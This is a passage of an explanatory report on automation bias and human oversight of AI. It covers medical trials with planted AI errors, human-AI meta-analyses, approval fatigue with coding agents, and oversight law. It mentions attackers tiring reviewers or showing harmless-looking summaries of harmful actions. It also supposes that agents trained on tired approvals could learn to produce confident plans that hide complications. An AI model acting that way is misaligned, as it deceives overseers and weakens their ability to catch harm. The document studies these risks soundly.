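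Chatbots raise a further question, because a physician can often choose whether to consult one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues that *NEJM AI* published in 2026, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers. The preprint gives these results:

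| Average over all six cases | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages include three cases in which the advice was sound for everyone. If the planted errors affected diagnoses only in the other three, the difference in correct diagnoses on those was about 37 points, twice the figure in the table. It was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison is with correct advice, so part of the difference comes from help that the group given flawed advice didn't get. Every participant had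 taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but it can't show whether the training reduced it.

### When experts reject the advice

Intensive-care physicians were much harder to mislead in a simulation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 of them in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. After seeing an AI's recommended doses, they could revise their own, and they said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

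The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In roughly 13 of the 76 encounters with unsafe advice, the physician would have let it through, and in about six of those the physician did not consult a senior colleague either. The nurse then argued for the AI in half of the unsafe cases, following a script with three attempts. Two physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the unsafe dose.

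Several features of the simulation made it easier to resist the AI's unsafe advice than it would be on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and specialists had confirmed beforehand that they were credible as errors. The physicians had already committed to a dose, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in advance of treatment. After every recommendation, the researchers also asked whether the physician would stop it, which served as a reminder to check the dose, and no hospital display gives such a reminder.

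A physician could reject a dangerous dose recommended by the AI and still prescribe more or less than before because of it. Festor and colleagues also measured how far each physician moved from their own first dose towards the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between them, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Unsafe doses were further from the physicians' first doses, so the same fraction can mean a larger change. The average dose of the blood-pressure drug shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians who moved most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

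The 19 physicians whose gaze the researchers could track looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. They apparently recognised a bad dose from what they already knew, which works when the dose is far outside normal practice. Catching a subtler error would require going back to the patient's data, which unsafe advice did not appear to prompt them to do.

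Physicians sometimes resist good advice as well. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who copied the model's answers would have done much better, so they were clearly not deferring to it wholesale. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) asked 50 physicians four questions about a patient with chest pain and let them revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those shown a video of a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black female patient. There was much room to improve, because only 12% had correctly answered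 the first question, whether to send the patient to the emergency department, before seeing the advice.

Whether readiness to change one's mind helps or harms thus depends on the aid. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied this readiness with an aid that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Forty radiographers and 54 students each judged three examinations, first alone and then with the AI's output. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about five percentage points overall and by nearly ten among the students. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, perhaps because the participants had answered first and had little reason to trust the aid.

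### Whether the task is the expert's own

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest an explanation for such contradictory results: many participants followed wrong advice because they had no reason to check it. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another two recruited people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of task, as they did in all four studies that found none.

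The idea is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it. The survey lists one study twice among the nine, and its three subgroups add up to ten. The count also gives small and large studies equal weight. More importantly, the radiologists rating mammograms and the cardiology fellows reading heart tracings were doing familiar work, and both groups made many more errors with wrong advice, so familiarity doesn't guarantee resistance. It may help mainly when it lets a person recognise the error at a glance, as the intensive-care physicians did.

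Skill at the task seems to matter more than professional status. In a study by Kücking and colleagues (2024), which Romeo and Conti summarise, 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds with the help of an AI system. Those who assessed wounds better on their own, and those with training in wound care, agreed less often with the system's wrong recommendations. Age made no significant difference.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it in a national-security setting, counting how often 9,000 adults in nine countries changed their answer to match advice. According to Romeo and Conti, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid relying on it, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge struck the best balance. Romeo and Conti attribute the middle group's over-reliance to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which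 people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with little initial trust would not rely on the AI however reliable it was, and that evidence of reliability, such as extensive training, mattered only once people had some trust.

These participants were members of the public, so the results do not give a rate for military analysts. Their knowledge of AI was also not randomly assigned, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. But the pattern is a reason for caution about staff who have used a chatbot for a few months and feel they understand it.

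### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu point out that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, an objection that applies to most of these experiments. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague will also make more errors. A trial that compares wrong AI advice with right AI advice therefore shows that bad advice does harm, but not that automation contributes to the harm. To show that, researchers would need another group that receives the same wrong advice from a human.

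Gaube and colleagues tested this in 2021 by giving radiologists and other physicians identical diagnostic advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Sánchez reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Romeo and Conti add that the radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. These results support the objection, and they also show that asking professionals whether they trust AI is a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

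A larger experiment with teachers found a difference, but only for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each saw one student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the proposal came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. The teachers then gave their own mark.

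Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off, whether the proposal was too harsh or too lenient. When it was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the proposal, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. These averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues report that the algorithm label widened the gap by 22%, based on a statistical model that estimates the difference at 0.30 points. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

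People may accept strictness from an AI that they would correct in a colleague. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to the teachers' views of the algorithm's ability and responsibility. That explanation is weak, because the teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise and may have adjusted them to fit their marking. On average, they also rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague, even though they corrected its harsh mark less. The effect was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. Like Horowitz and Kahn's results, this suggests that being comfortable with AI does not protect people from following its wrong advice.

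Most of the teachers' error occurred even without the algorithm label. Teachers who believed that a colleague had proposed the mark were still 1.39 points away from the fair mark, which they could have worked out by counting to four. The algorithm label added 0.20 to 0.30 points to that error. Part of the 1.39 points may come from the teachers' own marking habits, since no group marked the exercise without a proposal.

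Outside the professions, Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a clearer preference for machines in a game where participants decided whether to cooperate with another player for money. Participants relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI than on advice from a human expert, even when the AI's advice contradicted what they could see about the other player. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of sports judgments around the 2024 Olympic Games, people were more confident after receiving extra information from either an AI or an expert, and an AI label added only about 0.1 to their confidence rating.

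The objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seems largely right about the cause. Most of the harm in these experiments probably comes from receiving wrong advice at all, and believing that it came from a machine adds a smaller amount that varies with the task. But the harm to the patient is the same either way, and a hospital that installs an aid adds a new source of advice. The objection matters most when the hospital chooses a remedy, because teaching staff to be suspicious of machines would address the smaller part of the problem and leave them just as open to a colleague's mistake.

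### From the experiment's error rate to the real one

In most of these experiments, the aid was wrong far more often than one a hospital would buy. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, the automated heart diagnoses in half, ChatGPT's altered advice in three of six, and the intensive-care recommendations in one of three. Researchers use such high error rates because, with only one error in every hundred cases, each participant would have to work for days to see enough of them. Sánchez concludes from the mammography experiment that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not estimate the effect in routine screening.

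A high rate of wrong suggestions exaggerates total harm. The inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy is 62% when 30% of suggestions are wrong (0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%). If only 2% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, it would be 78.5%.

Experts might behave differently in practice, because participants who see an error in every third case have little chance to become careless. The experiments may therefore understate how likely a person is to follow each wrong output, even though they overstate how many there are. Other experimental conditions make participants more likely to follow wrong advice, since no patient suffers if they are careless, and they usually lack the medical history and the colleagues that might reveal an error in practice.

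Scepticism measured in a simulation needs the same adjustment. If 2% of an AI's recommendations were unsafe, and physicians rejected 83% of those and 29% of the safe ones, then of every 1,000 recommendations they would reject about 17 unsafe ones and 284 safe ones. Some of those 284 rejections would be reasonable, because experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis. But physicians who rejected advice that often would probably stop using the system or questioning it.

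Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. A quarter is well below the failure rates in the laboratory study of heart tracings, but it comes from errors the computer actually made in the care of real patients.

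The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, tested the overall effect of a working AI aid on 105,934 women screened for breast cancer. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had widely stopped looking wherever the AI flagged nothing, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The trial shows that mistakes made by following the AI did not outweigh its benefit, but not how often radiologists made them.

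Someone estimating the risk in a new setting can combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers respond to its misses as the ten eye-tracked readers did. Of every 1,000 cancers, the AI misses 100. Readers working alone would find 71 of those, but with the AI they find 39, which is 32 fewer. To offset that loss, the AI must help them find at least 32 more of the other 900, an improvement of about 3.6 percentage points. A good aid can achieve this. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity over all cancers rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. If the AI missed 30% of cancers in the hospital's own patients, however, readers would find 96 fewer of the cancers it missed, and they would have to find nearly 14 percentage points more of the rest to offset the loss.

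## Deciding what the human check is for and whether a person can do it

An organisation that has a person check an AI system's output may want better decisions than the system would make alone, which requires the person to correct more mistakes than they introduce. Or it may want decisions no worse than the person would make without the system, which requires the system to help the person more than it misleads them. A check can achieve one goal without the other, so an organisation that has not chosen between them cannot tell from the results whether the check works.

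### Better than the aid, or no worse than the person

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people from the same pool did several classification tasks, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. Two of the tasks gave very different results:

| Correct answers | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
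|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, which would meet the goal of a company that wanted its staff to do no worse than before. But people using the AI were four points less accurate than the AI alone, so a company that wanted to improve on the AI would have done better to use it without them. On the bird task, people and the AI together met both goals. A weak aid can make people less accurate. If reviewers are right 90% of the time alone, the aid is right 70% of the time, and the two together are right 85% of the time, the reviewers improve on the aid but would do better without it.

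Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain why, with equally accurate AIs, adding human judgment raised accuracy by 17 points over the AI alone when people classified birds but lowered it by four when they read reviews.

The choice of goal depends partly on whether the aid could decide alone. If law, ethics or safety rules that out, the useful comparison is between the person using the aid and the person working without it. If the organisation is free to choose, it has little reason to pay someone who makes the aid's decisions worse, unless that person does something that accuracy doesn't measure, such as hearing an appeal.

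### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with an AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If results follow a bell curve, that puts the average combination ahead of about 74% of people working alone. Compared with whichever partner was better alone, however, the combination usually did worse:

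| Combination compared with the better partner alone | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. When the AI performed better than the person, its advice improved people's decisions considerably, but they didn't match the AI because they overruled it too often or in the wrong cases. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand. Their average result was positive, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

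The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination because the baseline is whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores is often partly luck. This matters most when the two partners are about equally good. For anyone designing a safety check, a more serious limitation is that the pooled experiments measured average performance. A reviewer who prevents one catastrophe a year but adds a few trivial errors each week would look like a failure if judged by average accuracy.

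The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The latest run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

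The newer technology has therefore not removed the problem, although this evidence is weaker than an independent replication would be. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because researchers divide the work mainly on tasks that suit it.

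### What the person can see that the aid cannot

A hospital cannot tell from averages whether a particular person can check a particular aid. It should first ask whether its reviewers have evidence that the aid lacks. The radiologist in the X-ray example could open last year's film or call the doctor who ordered the scan. If the aid already compares the two films, her advantage shrinks. If she has only the image the aid has processed, and reads it less well than the aid does, she is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

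Evidence helps only if it makes the error visible. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures, each supposedly extracted by an AI from a table in a company report. The workers could see the whole table, with the rules for choosing a figure printed below it, so they had everything they needed to decide whether the figure was correct.

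Participants caught 82% of planted errors when a number was misspelt and about 77% when a figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when a figure broke one of the printed rules. On another table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of answers were correct. Because a reviewer who reliably catches typing errors may still miss most errors of interpretation, an organisation should list the kinds of mistake its AI makes and ask whether the reviewer could recognise each one.

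### What it costs to disagree

Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and missed more errors.

They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort made people object less often to correct and incorrect figures alike. That would be harmful in a check meant to stop dangerous errors, but could be useful where reviewers overrule too many correct answers.

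A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers who disliked AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who favoured it. However, four of the seven tables that counted towards the score had wrong figures, which gave suspicious workers an advantage. With an aid that is wrong once in a hundred cases, the same suspicion could lower accuracy. The paper therefore does not show that hospitals should recruit sceptics.

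If an organisation needs its reviewers to object, it can make objecting as easy as agreeing. For example, a reviewer could pass a doubtful case to a colleague instead of having to work out the right answer before the next case arrives. The colleague also needs enough time for this, or they will face the same pressure.

### A thousand requests in a day

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to approve or reject 1,000 requests, each of which comes with an AI's recommendation. Even without breaks, she has only about 29 seconds to open each file, review the request and record her decision. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent about 55 seconds on each table and still got about a third of them wrong.

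Suppose also that the AI is wrong on ten of the 1,000 requests, and that a proper check takes three minutes. The reviewer could then check 160 requests properly in a day. The table compares three ways of spending her time, with invented detection rates:

| How the reviewer spends the day | Wrong recommendations she sees | Wrong recommendations she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8 seconds on all 1,000, catching 15% of errors | 10 | 1.5 |
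| Three minutes on 160 chosen at random, catching 90% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Three minutes on the 160 riskiest, catching 90% | 8 | 7.2 |

Glancing at all 1,000 requests catches about as many errors as properly checking a random 160. But glancing produces 1,000 signatures that look like proper checks. With the random sample, the organisation knows that nobody checked the other 840 and can estimate how often the AI is wrong.

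Choosing the riskiest requests does much better if the rule for choosing them is good. The example assumes the rule finds eight of the ten errors. No person will see kinds of error that the rule's designer didn't foresee, so it makes sense to choose some of the 160 requests at random.

The rarity of errors also limits how often a reviewer can afford to be wrong herself. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that she corrects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that she wrongly overturns. She improves on the AI's accuracy only if

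*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If she glances at all 1,000 requests, she catches 1.5 errors, so her check reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than 1.5 of the 990 good recommendations. Few people are that careful at 29 seconds per request. People find it hard to improve on a very good aid partly because it leaves so few errors to catch. If the aid were wrong 20% of the time, she could wrongly change far more good recommendations and still reduce the total.

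The condition treats wrongly approving a request and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad, which they seldom are. If approving a wrong request does as much harm as rejecting 50 good ones, catching 1.5 errors justifies up to 75 wrongful rejections. An organisation that wants a person to prevent rare disasters should write down how many false alarms it will accept for each disaster prevented. Without that number, managers are likely to see mostly the false alarms and press the reviewer to object less.

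### How much the system does before a person can stop it

A reviewer who notices a mistake must also be able to prevent its consequences. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, provide a way to describe how much she can intervene. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital system might collect blood-pressure readings and calculate a trend automatically but leave the choice of drug to the physician.

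"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" describes a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. If the reviewer is distracted, the action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. If the action is irreversible, such as a payment or an injection, a person can't stop it above level 6 and can at most find out about it afterwards.

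Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by its effects on the person, including workload, *situation awareness* (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. By this account, an aid that marks the abnormal part of a heart tracing is safer when it fails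 than one that names the diagnosis.

Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that over 100,000 cases more automation prevents 1,000 routine errors, but it fails 100 times and operators recover from 60 of those failures instead of 80. The organisation then has 1,000 fewer routine errors and 20 more unrecovered failures, so it benefits only if an unrecovered failure does less than 50 times the harm of a routine error. That is probably true for typing errors on invoices but may well not be true in an aircraft.

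Researchers still cite the trade-off as a general finding, as Johnson (2025) does in a paper on human-centred industry. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it holds in complex workplaces. In a reply to Kaber, they agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often fail to match what people observe there. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face rather than constrained, artificial situations. Eighteen experiments are also too few to locate a boundary between stages precisely. The scale is still useful for stating what a person can stop and when, even if the predicted losses do not appear everywhere.

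### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. A common safeguard is for the agent to ask its user before it acts, which corresponds to level 5. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the user, who wants the work finished, must also judge whether each step is safe, keep the agent's plan in mind and foresee the consequences. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", since users who face one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve.

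*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises what several companies that sell agents told a US government consultation. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness, and Microsoft argued that an agent should ask people only about actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit the weakness by tiring reviewers out or by showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

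According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone isn't enough to show that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

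The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which was lower than their overall rate, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

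Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so the results need independent confirmation. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study. A programmer who knows which folder holds the only copy of a customer's data has evidence that these testers lacked, and more reason to be careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out the harmless commands that the testers and the classifier would each have blocked, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

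Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users had written rules that approve some commands automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. These users may have learned which tasks are safe or become tired of the requests, and it is impossible to tell which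 from usage data.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Asking users to review a plan is more promising than asking them to approve dozens of separate requests, because they know what they want done and can see whether the agent may have misunderstood. But users often reject a plan because they would prefer the work done differently, not because they have noticed a danger. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that experienced developers assume an agent will do what its plan says, so approving a plan cannot replace checking what the agent does.

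*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who spread their oversight over the whole job. They set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some treat passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. But tests catch only the errors they were written to check for, and the agent may have written the tests itself.

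Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving human attention for decisions that need judgment. An organisation could define what an agent may do without asking, use software to verify whatever needs no judgment, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together. The reviewer should have the expertise to judge the output and should not benefit from approving it. They also recommend rotating reviewers and planting known errors in the agent's output. Their paper is a position paper and includes no test of these measures on agents.

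They also warn developers who use people's approvals to train or evaluate an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and plans that hide complications, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. They present this as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed in a working product.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. This is compatible with its experiment, because a programmer who knows the system, examines one such change a day and can reject it has a far easier task than one who answers 200 requests between other jobs.

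### What the rules demand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

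Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement by itself. Planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can. A provider could give a reviewer a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, but only 29 seconds for each case.

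A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration interprets this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The condition concerns what the software makes possible and what its maker intends, and doesn't require evidence that clinicians on a busy ward carry out the review.

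The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Designers can therefore place the human decision where someone has time to think, for example when setting the area and duration of an operation. The directive also leaves them to decide what counts as appropriate.

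### When a required check makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore give governments a reason to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person may also take the blame for errors they had no real chance of catching.

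Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification. The office with 1,000 requests a day would have to show how many wrong recommendations its reviewer catches with 29 seconds per request, not just that it has a reviewer.

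One reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of Green's diagnosis but want developers and employers to give reviewers better tools, time and incentives. This reply answers the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it doesn't meet the demand for evidence, because nobody knows whether a redesigned check works until someone tests it.

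Defenders of human oversight can also cite the experiments showing that people with AI do better on average than people alone. An agency that drops an algorithm because its staff check it poorly may return to a worse process. These results support using the aid, but they don't show that the human check makes it safe. An official who claims that it does is making the mistake Green describes.

Another defence of human review is that reviewers do more than catch errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may want a person to hear their case, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. A reviewer can do this for the few who appeal, even if she cannot check all 1,000 decisions. Green's objection still applies if the agency claims that she also protects those who don't appeal.

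Some control tasks are better left without a human check. A car's anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure many times a second, and a driver who had to approve each release would crash. Bainbridge called the task of checking decisions at that speed impossible. An approval step there adds delay and occasional wrong vetoes, and catches few errors.

The case for full automation is strongest when engineers can define the correct action, test the system under the conditions it will meet and make it fail safely. It is much weaker for sepsis treatment, where experts disagree about the right dose, or for a benefit claim that depends on facts missing from the file.

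Mitchell and colleagues object that no system flexible enough to serve people's conflicting needs will be free of failures. Unlike brakes, a general-purpose agent has to handle such conflicts. Full automation also doesn't solve Bainbridge's problem that the operator who must take over after a failure is out of practice. An organisation that fully automates a task therefore still needs someone to watch the outcomes and switch the system off if they get worse. That person has far fewer decisions to make than someone reviewing 1,000 requests, and has hours to make each one.

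## Deciding when the person sees the machine's answer

An organisation that asks a person to check an aid's answers also has to decide when that person sees them. Health Education England advises letting clinicians form their own opinion first. This protects against anchoring, but it also makes a correct answer from the aid easier to reject, and an aid that repeats a clinician's mistake can still make the clinician more confident in it. Experiments comparing answers shown before and after people form an opinion have given conflicting results, partly because they used aids of very different quality.

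### Five possible orders

The radiologist's hospital could show her the aid's output as soon as she opens the film. It could instead ask for her reading first and let her revise it after seeing the output, hide the output until she requests it, or delay it for half a minute. Or it could never show her the output and send the film to a second radiologist whenever her reading differs from the aid's.

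| Order | What it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Aid first | Rejection of good advice | Anchoring and skipped searches |
| Person first, with a chance to revise | Anchoring and skipped searches | False confirmation, and clinging to a wrong first answer |
| Advice only on request | Anchoring, if the person thinks before asking | Mistakes the person is too confident to ask about |
| Delayed advice | Anchoring, if the person uses the delay to think | Everything that aid first leaves open, if they don't |
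| Independent readings by a person and the aid, with a second person settling disagreements | Anchoring, and giving in to the aid | Mistakes that the first reader and the aid share |

If the radiologist records "normal" before the aid displays "no finding", the aid can't have anchored her, but it can still cause false confirmation by making her more confident in a wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice, because the person may have kept their own view. A hospital that evaluates the aid by counting only changed answers will therefore miss every case of false confirmation.

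Answering first also gives people an answer to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 participants whose first answer differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis was small and exploratory, but it suggests that confident people tend to keep their first answers even when they are wrong. Professional pride may also make people reluctant to switch. *The Devil’s Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, argues that advice given after a first answer makes contradictions more noticeable and can threaten senior experts' professional identity.

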